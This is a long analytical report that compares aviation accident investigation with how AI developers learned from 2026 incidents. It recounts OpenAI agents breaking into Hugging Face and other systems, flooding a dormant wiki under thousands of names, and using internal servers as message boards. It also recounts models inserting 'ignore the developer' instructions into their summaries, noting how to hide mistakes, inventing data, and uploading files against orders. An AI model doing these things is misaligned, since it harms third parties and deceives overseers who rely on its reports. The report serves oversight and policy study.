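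In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a separate agency, writes and enforces the safety rules, so the NTSB can find fault with a rule without criticizing its own work. Specialists from the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts, but the NTSB keeps out their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. By law, nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Blameless postmortems at software companies also aim to find causes rather than assign blame, but the company investigates itself. Even the outside researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face could examine only the period OpenAI allowed.

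The NTSB turns its findings into numbered safety recommendations and sends each to the organization best able to act on it. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the agency tracks every recommendation until it is closed, usually for several years. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has to answer within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Manufacturers and airlines don't have to comply.

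In September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, and the mechanism had unscrewed in flight. The NTSB sent the manufacturer three recommendations, and the maintenance manual now requires mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism, instead of judging whether the old one is still good. The NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026. Future mechanics can follow the new procedure without knowing about the crash.

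The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, for all forms of transport. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% every year from 1988 to 2008, which is so steady that the rate is probably cumulative. In 2019 the NTSB reported that recipients had acted favorably on more than 80% of its recommendations. In 2025 it closed 67 recommendations with an acceptable result and nine with an unacceptable one.

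Four in five is a high share for an agency that can't compel anyone to act. But the rate gives a clearer paragraph in a manual the same weight as new equipment for every airliner, and a recipient has much more reason to refuse the equipment. An acceptable closure also means only that the recipient acted, whether or not the action worked.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it can issue an airworthiness directive. An operator then breaks the law each time it flies an aircraft that does not comply. The duty stays with the aircraft when it is sold. Its maintenance records must show the status of every directive, and the seller must give them to the buyer, so the lesson is kept even if an airline goes bankrupt. A directive does not carry over to the next design, however. To apply the lesson there, the FAA has to change the certification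 standards for new designs. AI developers have a similar problem with each new generation of models, and they have no common standard to which they can add the lesson.

Lessons about people's behavior go into training and checklists, which are the airline's responsibility. In 1978 a United Airlines crew near Portland, Oregon, was so absorbed in a landing gear problem that the aircraft ran out of fuel. The NTSB recommended training crews to speak up and share work. Airlines now have to provide this training, called crew resource management, but it spread unevenly. Haunschild and Sullivan describe a 1997 Southwest accident in which a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, and investigators listed the lack of joint training among six causes.

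Airlines keep pilots from becoming lax about checklists by having the two pilots check each other and by sending captains back to the simulator or an examiner about every six months. These checks are expensive, and they work because the monitoring is ongoing.

### Near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach and survived. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard of it.

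Two years later the FAA and NASA started the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for such reports. NASA runs it and removes the names, so the FAA does not learn who reported. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Nobody has to act on a report, though NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The lessons stay available in a searchable public database, but because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how often something happens.

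The FAA has added other voluntary programs since the late 1990s. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported themselves and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights, and the next crew might have made the same mistake.

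The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings the FAA together with airlines, manufacturers and unions, started in 1997 as part of a program that concentrated on past accidents. The problems it chose had caused over three-quarters of fatal airline accidents from 1988 to 1997, according to *Aviation Safety*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. CAST later added a shared database, ASIAS, to look for hazards before they cause an accident. By 2018 the operators that supplied data to ASIAS accounted for 99% of US commercial flights, and CAST's members had adopted more than 100 safety measures.

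The database also lets CAST check its own remedies. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground, and it has nearly eliminated one of the most common kinds of fatal crash. Reports showed that it sometimes gave false warnings and that pilots were starting to disregard it. CAST worked out when the false warnings occurred and adopted two measures, and reports of them fell. None of the AI developers promised a public check of this kind in their postmortems.

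Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but the FAA expects them to assess the risks CAST identifies. Its inspectors may more closely watch an airline that hasn't done so. Since 2018, every scheduled US airline has also needed a safety management system, in which a specific executive is accountable for safety. When that executive leaves, the duty passes to a successor.

The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures this risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half the people aboard counts as half a planeload. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents, which amount to 13.9 planeloads. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST for the 83% drop, though it is often treated as CAST's achievement. The United States also had several large crashes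 in the mid-1990s, so if the starting figure includes them, the risk would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

### What researchers have found

Haunschild and Sullivan studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They wanted to know whether an airline learns more from accidents with many different causes or from accidents with similar ones. Two coders sorted the causes in NTSB reports into 23 categories, and the researchers measured the variety of causes as

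H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They then compared each airline's accident rate with the variety of its causes over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight.

Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. The researchers suggest that varied causes push an airline to look past the last person who made a mistake. One executive described two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing. In the other, a mechanic forgot to put covers back on the engines, and both engines lost their oil. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that both men had been hurrying to keep departures on time.

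The benefit was mainly limited to airlines with few types of aircraft. Airlines with varied fleets learned more from other airlines' experience and from better technology.

In *Failing to learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied orbital rocket launches from 1957 to 2004 and found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes. Knowledge from success also faded faster, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

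Both studies face a serious statistical objection. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the usual method, which predicts the next failure from the numbers of past successes and failures. The researchers generated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so that no learning was possible, but the method still indicated learning. It usually gave the same result when they repeated the test with new random data.

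The way past failures are counted makes organizations seem to learn from them. The count goes up only after a failure, so each stretch between two increases is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within a stretch, accumulating successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. Each new failure starts another run of successes, which looks as if the organization had learned something. Using a better method, the researchers found no direct evidence that liver transplant teams learned from failure.

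The critics list both the airline study and the launch study among those with similar designs, but they did not rerun either. Their objection applies more to Madsen and Desai, who counted all past successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, which is closer to the remedy the critics suggest, and their main result concerns the variety of causes. Still, neither study is a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

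Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied how long learning lasts in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They developed their theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards these companies applied for fewer patents, tested more and published more about new trials. Over time they became less cautious, and other priorities led to new errors. The researchers name staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without an error among the reasons.

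Patents and articles are an indirect measure of what managers care about, and drug companies differ from airlines. But the result bears on how to interpret AI developers' behavior after an incident. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when this theory predicts the most caution. The same decision in 2029, after three years without an incident, would be much better evidence that OpenAI had kept the lesson.

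### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and had told airlines that existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the new model.

The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit helped them switch off the motor that MCAS was using, and they landed safely. Their written report left out the most alarming symptoms and the fact that they had switched off the motor. Indonesian investigators listed this omission among the contributing factors because it left the mechanics and the next crew unaware of what had happened.

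Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to add flight manual instructions for handling a tail that keeps moving on its own. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a further remedy the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying with the same software while Boeing worked on a new version.

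On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same system activated, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the motor, as the new instructions said to, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that. US airlines could not carry passengers in it again for more than a year and a half, until the FAA required simulator training and software that compares two sensors.

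The second crash is as clear a recurrence as any in this report. Both crashes had the same cause, which Boeing and the FAA had identified before the second, and the 2020 remedy would have prevented both. The 2018 directive used aviation's strongest tool and quickly reached every operator, but its remedy was weak by the ranking of software fixes, because it put the lesson in a document when the design needed to change.

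The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The FAA's *AVS Workforce Plan FY 2026* (2026) describes hiring more certification engineers and strengthening oversight of delegated work. Correcting the certification process took longer than correcting the software.

### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB reported that existing data already showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That was about 1.6 for every 100 airline flights there. On 85 of those occasions, about two a month, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and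 200 feet vertically. A helicopter flying at the highest altitude its route allowed could pass 75 feet below a jet approaching one of the runways.

Pilots had also reported such encounters through the voluntary programs. The FAA had the data, but apparently no rule set the number of close passes at one place that would require someone to move the route. Within weeks of the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that part of the route to helicopters whenever the runway was in use, and the FAA made the change, which it could have done at any time in the years before.

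Some of the warning signs were visible. After several near misses on runways, the FAA held a safety summit in 2023, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Safety Incidents Trigger Broad Search Of Possible Factors* (2023) reported that the organizers expected CAST to play a key role in the response. The summit concentrated on runways, but the next disaster happened in the air.

The FAA's safety targets were too loose to give early warning of a decline. For fiscal years 2016 to 2020, the agency set limits of 5.7 to 6.7 deaths per 100 million people aboard US airlines (FAA, 2021). The actual rates were between 0.1 and 0.76, so they could have risen several times over without exceeding the limits. In January 2026 the FAA announced the largest reorganization in its history, with a single office for safety oversight and one approach to risk for the whole agency (FAA, 2026).

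### Columbia and Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch on January 28, 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, but managers came to accept it because those flights had returned safely. The investigating commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office.

Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, 2003, and again all seven astronauts died. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 earlier flights for which there were usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who asked for pictures of the damaged wing in orbit didn't get them.

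The Columbia investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They devoted a chapter to the parallels with Challenger and concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the first accident. NASA had redesigned the seals that failed on Challenger, and they did not fail again. It had also created a safety office, but the office depended on the shuttle program for much of its money and information, so it could not easily stop the program. The schedule was also tight in both cases.

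An AI developer can make the same mistake if it repairs the reward signal or network route that failed but doesn't change how it decides whether a warning matters. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) write that the promises of event analysis were "only partly kept", and use Columbia as an example.

### Which parts would work for AI

Aviation's system depends on conditions that AI developers mostly don't have. The number of flights is roughly known, so crashes can be expressed as a rate. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents on 38.7 million flights, where the five-year average would predict about seven, and the difference is not statistically meaningful. Accident counts still depend on the definition used. IATA counted 51 accidents that year, while Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which includes commercial airliners of all types, lists 101. For AI agents there is no agreed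 definition of an accident and no public count of tasks from which to calculate a rate.

Causes are also harder to establish in AI than in aviation. Aviation investigators can see from the wreckage that a lock ring was missing, and they have a standard scheme that classifies human causes at four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organization. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, contrast this with databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on public information and so lack records such as the agent's chain of thought. Even a developer with every record may be unsure of the cause, as OpenAI was about GPT-4o's flattery.

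AI's faster pace of change is another obstacle to copying aviation's process. The Otter first flew in 1951, so three and a half years from crash to closed recommendation is a small part of the aircraft's life. After that long, hardly anyone may still be using an AI model that failed. Aviation's slow process would suit the parts of AI development that stay in place longer, such as sandboxes, monitoring, launch rules and the code that computes rewards.

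Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so one directive protects all of them. AI developers each train their own models, but they do share software and benchmarks. When OpenAI's agents found a flaw in the compression tool Brotli, the fix was useful to everyone who ran Brotli, much like a directive.

Airlines also share an interest in safety, because a crash at one makes passengers nervous about all of them, while AI developers may gain customers when a rival fails. The difference is smaller than it looks, since Boeing had commercial reasons to keep pilot training short, and governments responded to the Hugging Face attack by questioning the whole AI industry.

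| Aviation practice | What an AI developer could do now | What is missing for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Invite outsiders and let them set the scope | Power to demand access |
| Recommendations tracked until closed | Number its corrective actions, name owners, publish their status | An outsider who decides when to close one |
| Airworthiness directives | Make a fix compulsory for all its teams | A regulator, and causes clear enough for an order |
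| Recurrent training | Rehearse stopping a training run | Nothing |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Collect them inside the company | A neutral recipient and protection from penalties |
| Joint data analysis | Share faults in common tools | Common definitions and counts |

Two of these practices need neither a new law nor a rival's cooperation. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether to stop a run after an agent had got online. Pilots repeatedly rehearse engine failure on takeoff because they have no time to discuss it when it happens. On-call staff could rehearse stopping a run the same way, with an unannounced alert every few months. Each rehearsal would also test whether the automatic stop still worked.

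A company could track the promises in its postmortems with little effort. A public page listing each promise, its owner and its status would let outsiders see which ones the company had dropped.

Confidential reporting is more difficult to copy. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works because NASA, which runs it, has no power over the pilots and the FAA has agreed to give up most penalties. An employee who reports a near miss to her own managers has neither protection. Confidentiality also has a drawback. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (2025) would indefinitely withhold from the public what companies submit to a new national registry of safety issues, including whether they had adopted a recommended measure. The FAA argues, probably correctly, that companies would otherwise submit less. But the public could not see when a company or regulator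 has a warning and does nothing, as happened in Washington.

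## Incident reporting rules, outside evaluators and learning between companies

United's warning about the approach to Dulles airport never reached TWA, and AI developers had a similar gap in sharing warnings in 2026. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cyber tests, the earliest in April. Meta also found its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed such incidents months after they happened. ITPro traced the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one contractor, the security testing firm Irregular.

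Each developer could investigate its own tests and change its own practice. Anthropic, for example, halted its external cyber evaluations. But such changes don't protect the contractor's other customers. If the first developer to find a bad setup had told the contractor, and the contractor had then checked every other customer's tests, some of the later incidents might not have happened. The main reporting rules for AI would not have required either step, because reports under those rules go to governments and not to competitors.

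An outsider who received all the companies' reports could have noticed the common supplier. The outsider's record would also survive when a developer reorganizes, changes its strategy or loses the people who remember the incident.

### The abandoned wiki

One such record already existed by accident. From May 24, 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents used more than 3,700 names and shared answers to timed research tasks. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages.

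SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety research group, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on September 4. The history also showed that visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco had started reading the site, in the way a person would, on June 21. The agents stopped editing the next day.

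If those visitors were OpenAI staff, as the addresses suggest, somebody at the company had seen agents coordinating on a public website six days before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI could have limited the damage in July by connecting the two events. It could also have told the public about the wiki in June, more than two months before Nightingale did.

OpenAI admitted on September 5 that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developer intends, "largely as a research question" to report in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face attack harmed the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through the usual process for security incidents. The wiki seemed to OpenAI like more of the behavior it had already described in its research. According to Reuters,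 OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines, but notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI was right about the gap in the rules, but the gap did not prevent it from telling the public, and the wiki's owners would have had an obvious interest in knowing who was filling their site.

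Other cases also came out through third parties. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had published them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. ITPro mentions that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website.

### Six incidents and a voluntary deadline

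On September 16 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model added instructions to summaries of its own work, including to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves notes on hiding mistakes and inventing missing data.
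- A model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, failed to find the earnings figures it needed, and made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites, twice, so that they could cite them or search for an image.
- Agents used an internal OpenAI software server as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to the public internet, although OpenAI had told them to use only local files.

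OpenAI published some of these cases months after discovering them. It discovered the altered summaries on August 9, the notes on hiding mistakes on July 9, and the search for passwords on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It published them 38, 69 and 114 days later, respectively. One of the uploads dated from October 2025, and OpenAI apparently didn't notice it until the following May.

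Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether the public should know, and an employee they overrule can take the case to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. By that standard, it published even the August case weeks late. OpenAI has also stopped saving cases for occasional collections, and will report a behavior before fully fixing it.

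The most serious incidents have the least certain reporting deadline. OpenAI puts complex incidents, particularly those that affect third parties, on a slower track with no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company may publish a first notice while it investigates, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons. This is reasonable, since a hurried account of an open security flaw helps attackers. But OpenAI could still have promised a first notice within a week and left only the timing of the details open.

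The framework covers the first step of learning from an incident, which is noticing it. According to Gulf News, investigators have to determine what happened, what they still don't know, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. The list doesn't include checking six months later that the remedy is still in place. OpenAI also warns that the six reports are neither a full account of known cases nor evidence of how often such behavior occurs. If it keeps publishing, the number of reports would reflect OpenAI's decisions to publish as much as its models' misbehavior.

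### What the law requires

OpenAI can't drop legal duties the way it can drop its own framework. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that signed it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

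| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | OpenAI's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Among others, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; in some cases, a model deceiving its developer | A safety incident involving a frontier model | Misalignment that OpenAI thinks worth disclosing |
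| Deadline | 5 days for the breach, 15 for the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public |
| Public sees the report | No | No, only a yearly anonymous summary | No, only a yearly overview from the office | Yes |
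| Check on corrective actions | The developer describes its response; the AI Office can ask more | None required | Up to the new office | None outside OpenAI |

The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadline for filing it. The July attack injured nobody, so California's law would cover it only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit the behavior and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualifies. The wiki would probably not count under any of the three laws. None of them reliably covers the small events that come before a large one, which is why aviation collects near misses separately.

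The developer is also the first to judge whether an event must be reported. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff look into a possible safety incident and then determine whether the law requires a report. OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned and deal with open action items. It could instead require a postmortem for every incident it reports to a government, as Google does for outages that users notice, and the agency that receives the report could ask to see the postmortem.

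Illinois's SB 315 relies instead on outside audits. An auditor can in principle come back a year later and ask to see a control that the developer promised after an incident. An agency that only collects reports will not learn if that control is gone.

The AI Office might receive reports from three companies about the same contractor and see the connection. Because the reports are confidential, a small developer about to hire that contractor can't see it unless the office publishes a warning. The rules don't prevent such a warning, and an agency could issue one without naming the companies that reported.

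### What other companies can learn without the law

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect cases largely from news reports, so an entry survives even if the company involved removes its own account of the incident. But they can miss incidents that journalists haven't discovered. Neither could have listed the wiki before September, because no journalist knew of it.

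Developers have occasionally tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house evaluations on each other's public models in early summer 2025, then published the results in parallel. The evaluations covered sycophancy, among other faults, only a few months after the GPT-4o flattery incident. This is a good way to pass on a lesson, because a company receives a working test for a fault it has never had. Each company also publishes results that the other cannot quietly withdraw. But the exercise depended on an agreement between direct competitors, and either could decline the next round.

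OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a developer's answers, apparently OpenAI's, to a questionnaire on risk management. The developer answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those shared by other organizations, to identify risks. An example of a change it had made after reading such a report would have been much more informative.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

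Outside researchers can also keep a record by going into the company. On September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. OpenAI announced the first four on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
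| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | At first, that run only | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

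The four evaluators have access to unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behavior, and METR also gets snapshots of a model partway through training. METR sets its own priorities within its one run. Wijk and colleagues had much less access in the summer.

Apollo seems to have negotiated the publication terms most carefully. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical obstacles, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it because a finding looks bad. Apollo can say how any redaction OpenAI requests affects the conclusions.

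The weakest term covers what employees tell Apollo in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This restriction does little harm when the question is about a model's behavior, since Apollo can test the model, but much more when the question is about institutional memory. Only people and their messages could answer the questions that OpenAI left open about the warnings of May and June.

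None of the evaluators can read those messages. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). By her reading, only two of the four evaluators can talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wants to walk it back.

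OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The first point is fair, since even the EU code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Transluce also plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

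Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) OpenAI's protocols do cover conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods. Goodfire is the hardest of the four evaluators to call independent, because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug their models. But according to thezvi, The Information reported that Goodfire turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI.

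Perhaps the bigger problem is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed to analyze internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope is narrower. An evaluator with the August plan could have asked for the control behind each item and set off an alert to see whether anyone stopped the run. That would take a few weeks, and it is the check a company is least likely to keep doing internally.

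OpenAI can also end the arrangement by not renewing the pilots. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's ends after four months. What Apollo has published by then will stay public, and METR's staff will still remember what they saw in August and November. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of September, but that accord isn't binding either.

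### California's lawsuit

OpenAI can't end California's scrutiny after four months, as it can with its outside evaluators. On the day OpenAI announced the evaluators, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on general laws that apply to any business. Bonta argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

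The state claims that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. It is unclear what the number counts, because the office also refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", and an agent can escape its limits without attacking anyone. The number is also hard to compare with the more than 100 organizations that OpenAI has notified, since one incident may affect many of them. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes access to foreign governments' databases of sensitive health information.

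California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. No court has tested the allegations.

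OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI is right that other developers' models have broken into real systems, but it didn't say in its reply whether the figure of 80 is correct.

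If the case continues, it will create records that OpenAI can't edit. A court can order a company to produce its emails, make engineers testify under oath, and keep an order in force for years after the managers who agreed to it have left. A settlement could include the dated, checkable commitments that the company's postmortems lack.

### Whether liability makes companies write less

A lawsuit like California's may also lead developers to put less in writing. Allspaw's case for blameless postmortems, that engineers who fear punishment withhold details, applies to companies too. NPR reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its complaint, which gives lawyers at other developers a concrete reason to advise against reports as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders might not see the damage, because staff could keep publishing short accounts but stop recording, even internally, who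 had seen a warning.

Some simple arithmetic shows when silence pays. Let L be what an incident costs a company in lawsuits and lost business if it reports the incident itself, E the extra cost if someone else reveals that it kept quiet, and q the chance that someone does. Silence is expected to cost q(L + E), so it is cheaper than reporting whenever

q < L / (L + E)

If being caught doubles a company's loss (E = L), it does better by staying silent when the chance of discovery is below 50%. That threshold falls to 25% if being caught quadruples the loss (E = 3L), or if E stays equal to L but the law halves the loss for companies that report promptly. For the wiki, q was high because anyone could read the edit history. For the message board on OpenAI's internal server, it was close to zero until an investigation began. Companies don't decide by calculation alone, and many of OpenAI's staff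 clearly want to publish. But the formula shows why lower penalties for prompt reports, higher penalties for concealment, and evaluators who might discover the incident anyway reinforce one another.

The events of 2026 don't support the strong version of the objection. By early September, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta opened his formal investigation that month. OpenAI still published its six incidents and adopted its disclosure framework. Its silence about the wiki began in June, before the attack had drawn any state's attention. Outside pressure seems so far to have produced more disclosure than it prevented, though a large judgment against OpenAI could change that.

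In aviation, US law keeps the NTSB's analysis out of lawsuits but leaves the wreckage and maintenance records available to both sides. For AI, a legislature could similarly protect a developer's causal analysis and list of corrective actions if the developer sends them to an agency on time, while leaving logs, dates and any concealment unprotected. In return, the agency would have the right to come back after a year, or after the next model, and ask to see each control working.
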